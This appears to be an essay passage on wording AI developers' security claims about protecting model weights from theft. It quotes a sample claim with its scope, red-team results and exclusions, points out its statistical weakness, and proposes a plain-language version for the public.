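> As of 1 December 2026, our restricted clusters protect the model weights stored in them against theft by OC3 outsiders, meaning up to ten experienced professionals with several months, $1 million, any AI tools now on sale, and no initial access. We estimate that the chance of a successful theft by such a team before 1 June 2027 is at most 5%. Two outside teams of this size, given full plans of the network, each spent three months trying to steal a dummy file of weights and failed. We make no claim about employees or contractors, OC4 or OC5 operations, copies of the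 weights stored elsewhere, customers who misuse our products, or AI agents that we run inside the clusters. The national cybersecurity agency has agreed to warn us of OC4 operations that it detects. Nobody has accepted responsibility for stopping OC5 operations. This claim expires on 1 June 2027, or earlier if we change the network or learn of a successful attack on a similar one.

Readers can also see the statement's weak point. If the two attempts were independent, their failure would show with 95% confidence only that such a team's chance of success is below about 78%. The estimate of 5% therefore depends mainly on the developer's judgement, and a regulator can ask for the reasons behind that judgement or for more tests.

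Most people won't read a paragraph like this, and newspapers won't print it. The developer should therefore write the short version too, instead of leaving that to somebody who may shorten it to "safe":

> Two teams of professional hackers failed to steal a dummy copy of our AI model this year. We haven't shown that we could stop a foreign intelligence service or one of our own staff, and we will test again by June.
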